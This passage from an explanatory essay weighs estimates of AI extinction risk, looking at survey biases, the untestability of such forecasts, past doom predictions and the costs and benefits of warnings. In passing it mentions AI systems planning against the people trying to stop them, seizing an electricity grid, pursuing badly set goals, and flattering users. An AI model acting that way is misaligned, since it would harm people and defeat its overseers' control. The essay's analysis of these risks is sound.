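Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

Only 10 percent of the people invited responded, so the results could have been very different if everyone had. About 51 percent of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. If only 20 percent of the non-respondents would have said the same, the true share would be about 23 percent. Nothing shows that non-respondents were less worried, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and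 Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* asked an audience at Harvard University a question adapted from AI Impacts'. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question was also slightly different. The same caution applies to interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, because Palisade found them through its own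 contacts and admits that they are not representative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more.

None of the AI Impacts questions in the table separates extinction from disempowerment. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, gives some idea of how much the distinction matters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly, and at 10 percent if AI matched or surpassed the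 best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, but so would an epidemic that killed one person in ten. Experts who hold these views must therefore put the chance of sudden extinction this century below 10 percent, and probably well below it, even if progress is fast. AI Impacts' figures may be higher because its respondents were different, because its general question had no deadline, or because some researchers expect people to lose power without dying. Quoting the 10 percent median as the chance that AI will kill everyone misreports the survey.

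### Prophecies and past predictions of doom

RAND's Michael Vermeer objects that predictions of extinction are untestable "prophecies", and his objection applies to all these numbers. In Scientific American he described pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues similarly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become like religious arguments.

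Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, compares swapping estimates of the odds of extinction to a late-night student conversation. It also repeats Gary Marcus's complaint that most of the insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields where they imagine it would start. Engineered disease is one such imagined start. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a virus requires getting the sequence, temperature and environment right, and that a single misplaced piece ruins the result.

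Some of the people who give odds concede much of this. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton says "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and then calls 10 percent not unreasonable.

Putting a date on an extinction forecast does little to make it testable. Nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival may barely favor one forecast over another. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10 percent chance and another gives it 0.1 percent. Their forecasts imply a 90 percent and a 99.9 percent chance of survival. If humanity survives, that result was only about 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, so it doesn't prove either wrong.

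Vermeer is therefore right that nobody can check the figures the way insurers check fire risk. But people can test forecasts of earlier steps. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Over time, people can use forecasts like this to learn whose judgement about AI is reliable, though not how likely AI is to go from killing 50 people to killing everyone.

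A government still has to decide what to do, even if it decides to do nothing. If a proposal would be sensible whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the government can act without settling on an estimate. If the proposal makes sense only at 10 percent, Vermeer's objection is a serious reason to hesitate.

Another reason for doubt is that people have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and it has survived so far. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes fears that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation. It dates the first widely believed prediction of this kind to the years after the First World War, when many writers expected increasingly powerful weapons to cause the collapse. The essay suggests that a common social pattern may lie behind these predictions, but accepts that each has its own reasoning,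 which people should judge separately.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how far a list of failures can take the argument. If *n* predictions have failed and none has come true, the rule gives the next one a chance of

1/(*n* + 2)

After 20 failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 4.5 percent chance of coming true, close to the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. This estimate is generous because the rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. A more sceptical starting point would give a lower figure, but no number of failures can bring it to zero.

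Surviving past dangers is also weak evidence about a new one. The rule treats all the predictions as examples of the same thing, but a shortage of coal has little in common with a machine that can plan against the people trying to stop it. Also, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. If humanity had faced ten dangers that each had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, it would have had only an 11 percent chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would still have seen ten predictions fail.

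That second reply does not excuse every failed prediction. Some people predicted mass starvation from overpopulation, which survivors would have recorded, so its absence counts against that kind of forecast. Other predictions were partly right. Palladium credits some writers between the wars with foreseeing the bombing of cities, although they overestimated what it would achieve. Fear of another war also helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building, and a warning may look mistaken afterwards because people acted on it.

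### When a warning is worth giving

Asking whether warnings about AI are justified can mean asking whether they are accurate or whether giving them does any good. An accurate warning states the outcome, how likely it is and how strong the evidence is. "Feeds prove that AI will kill us all" meets none of these requirements. A warning that companies may leave a known fault in a dangerous system for years is accurate, and the record of social-media feeds directly supports it.

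Warnings can also become less accurate when others report them. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as a chance of more than 10 percent "this decade". The article itself correctly gives his period as the next ten years, which is several years longer.

Whether an accurate warning is worth giving depends on what it changes. As a rough guide, it is worth giving if

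*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that chance which the warning removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of giving the warning. With *p* at 5 percent and 8.3 billion people alive, a warning that removed just a thousandth of the risk would save 415,000 lives on average.

That result depends on *r*, which nobody knows. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that policymakers need to know what effect an action will have, and that they can't learn this from an estimate of the chance of doom. A warning could even make *r* negative. If it persuades a government that superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever made, the government may hurry to build it first. Because *L* is so large, the formula also justifies almost any warning about extinction, however weak the evidence, if we assume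 the warning helps a little.

A false alarm can do harm. Governments may restrict useful technology, and people may ignore the next warning. Even when a warning correctly puts the risk at 5 percent, the disaster will not happen 19 times out of 20, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Someone who said only "this could kill us" then has no good answer, whereas a stated probability can at least be compared with the rest of that person's forecasts.

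Talking Points Memo's main concern is that a focus on extinction could lead people to neglect other harms. It argues that any other problem looks trivial next to the death of everyone, even a rogue system seizing the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locking people out. It also criticises people who reflexively dismiss warnings of extinction, and accepts that it may be a very real risk.

AI researchers worry about both kinds of harm, but more of them worry about the harms that most resemble those of social media. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77 percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals, which is the danger that leads to extinction in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

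Critics also charge that warnings of doom help sell AI. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, notes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares at enormous valuations, which investors will pay only for an extremely powerful technology. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and does not claim that the warnings are insincere or the danger invented.

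A motive of this kind makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose a chief executive would warn of extinction 60 percent of the time if the danger were serious, and 50 percent of the time if it were slight, because the warning impresses investors either way. Hearing the warning should then raise the odds that the danger is serious by only 20 percent. A warning from someone who loses money by giving it deserves more weight, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

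Commercial motives cannot fully explain the warnings. Serazio himself points out that signatories of an open letter made very similar pleas in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Meta also had a commercial motive, which led it to keep its unflattering experiment on Facebook users private. An AI company could speak freely about a future superintelligence while keeping quiet about faults in the chatbot it sells today. If it did, its warnings about superintelligence would not be evidence that it is open about its current product.

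Silence can also do harm. Outsiders learned how Facebook's managers had handled the 2018 ranking change only because an employee leaked the documents three years later. If AI researchers who think their work could kill everyone say nothing for fear of seeming hysterical, the public loses evidence from the people who know the systems best. Delay may also do more harm than it did with other dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, says people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI.

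How strong the evidence for a warning must be depends on what the speaker asks for. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on the pace of development: 34 percent wanted it faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent unchanged. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not prove that opinion has shifted.

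The social-media record is enough to justify asking AI developers to let outside researchers see training rewards and test results. This access would help with sycophancy and other present faults in any case, and little would be lost if the fear of extinction turned out to be groundless. A permanent ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever good such a system might do, and the case for one has to rest mainly on evidence about advanced AI itself.
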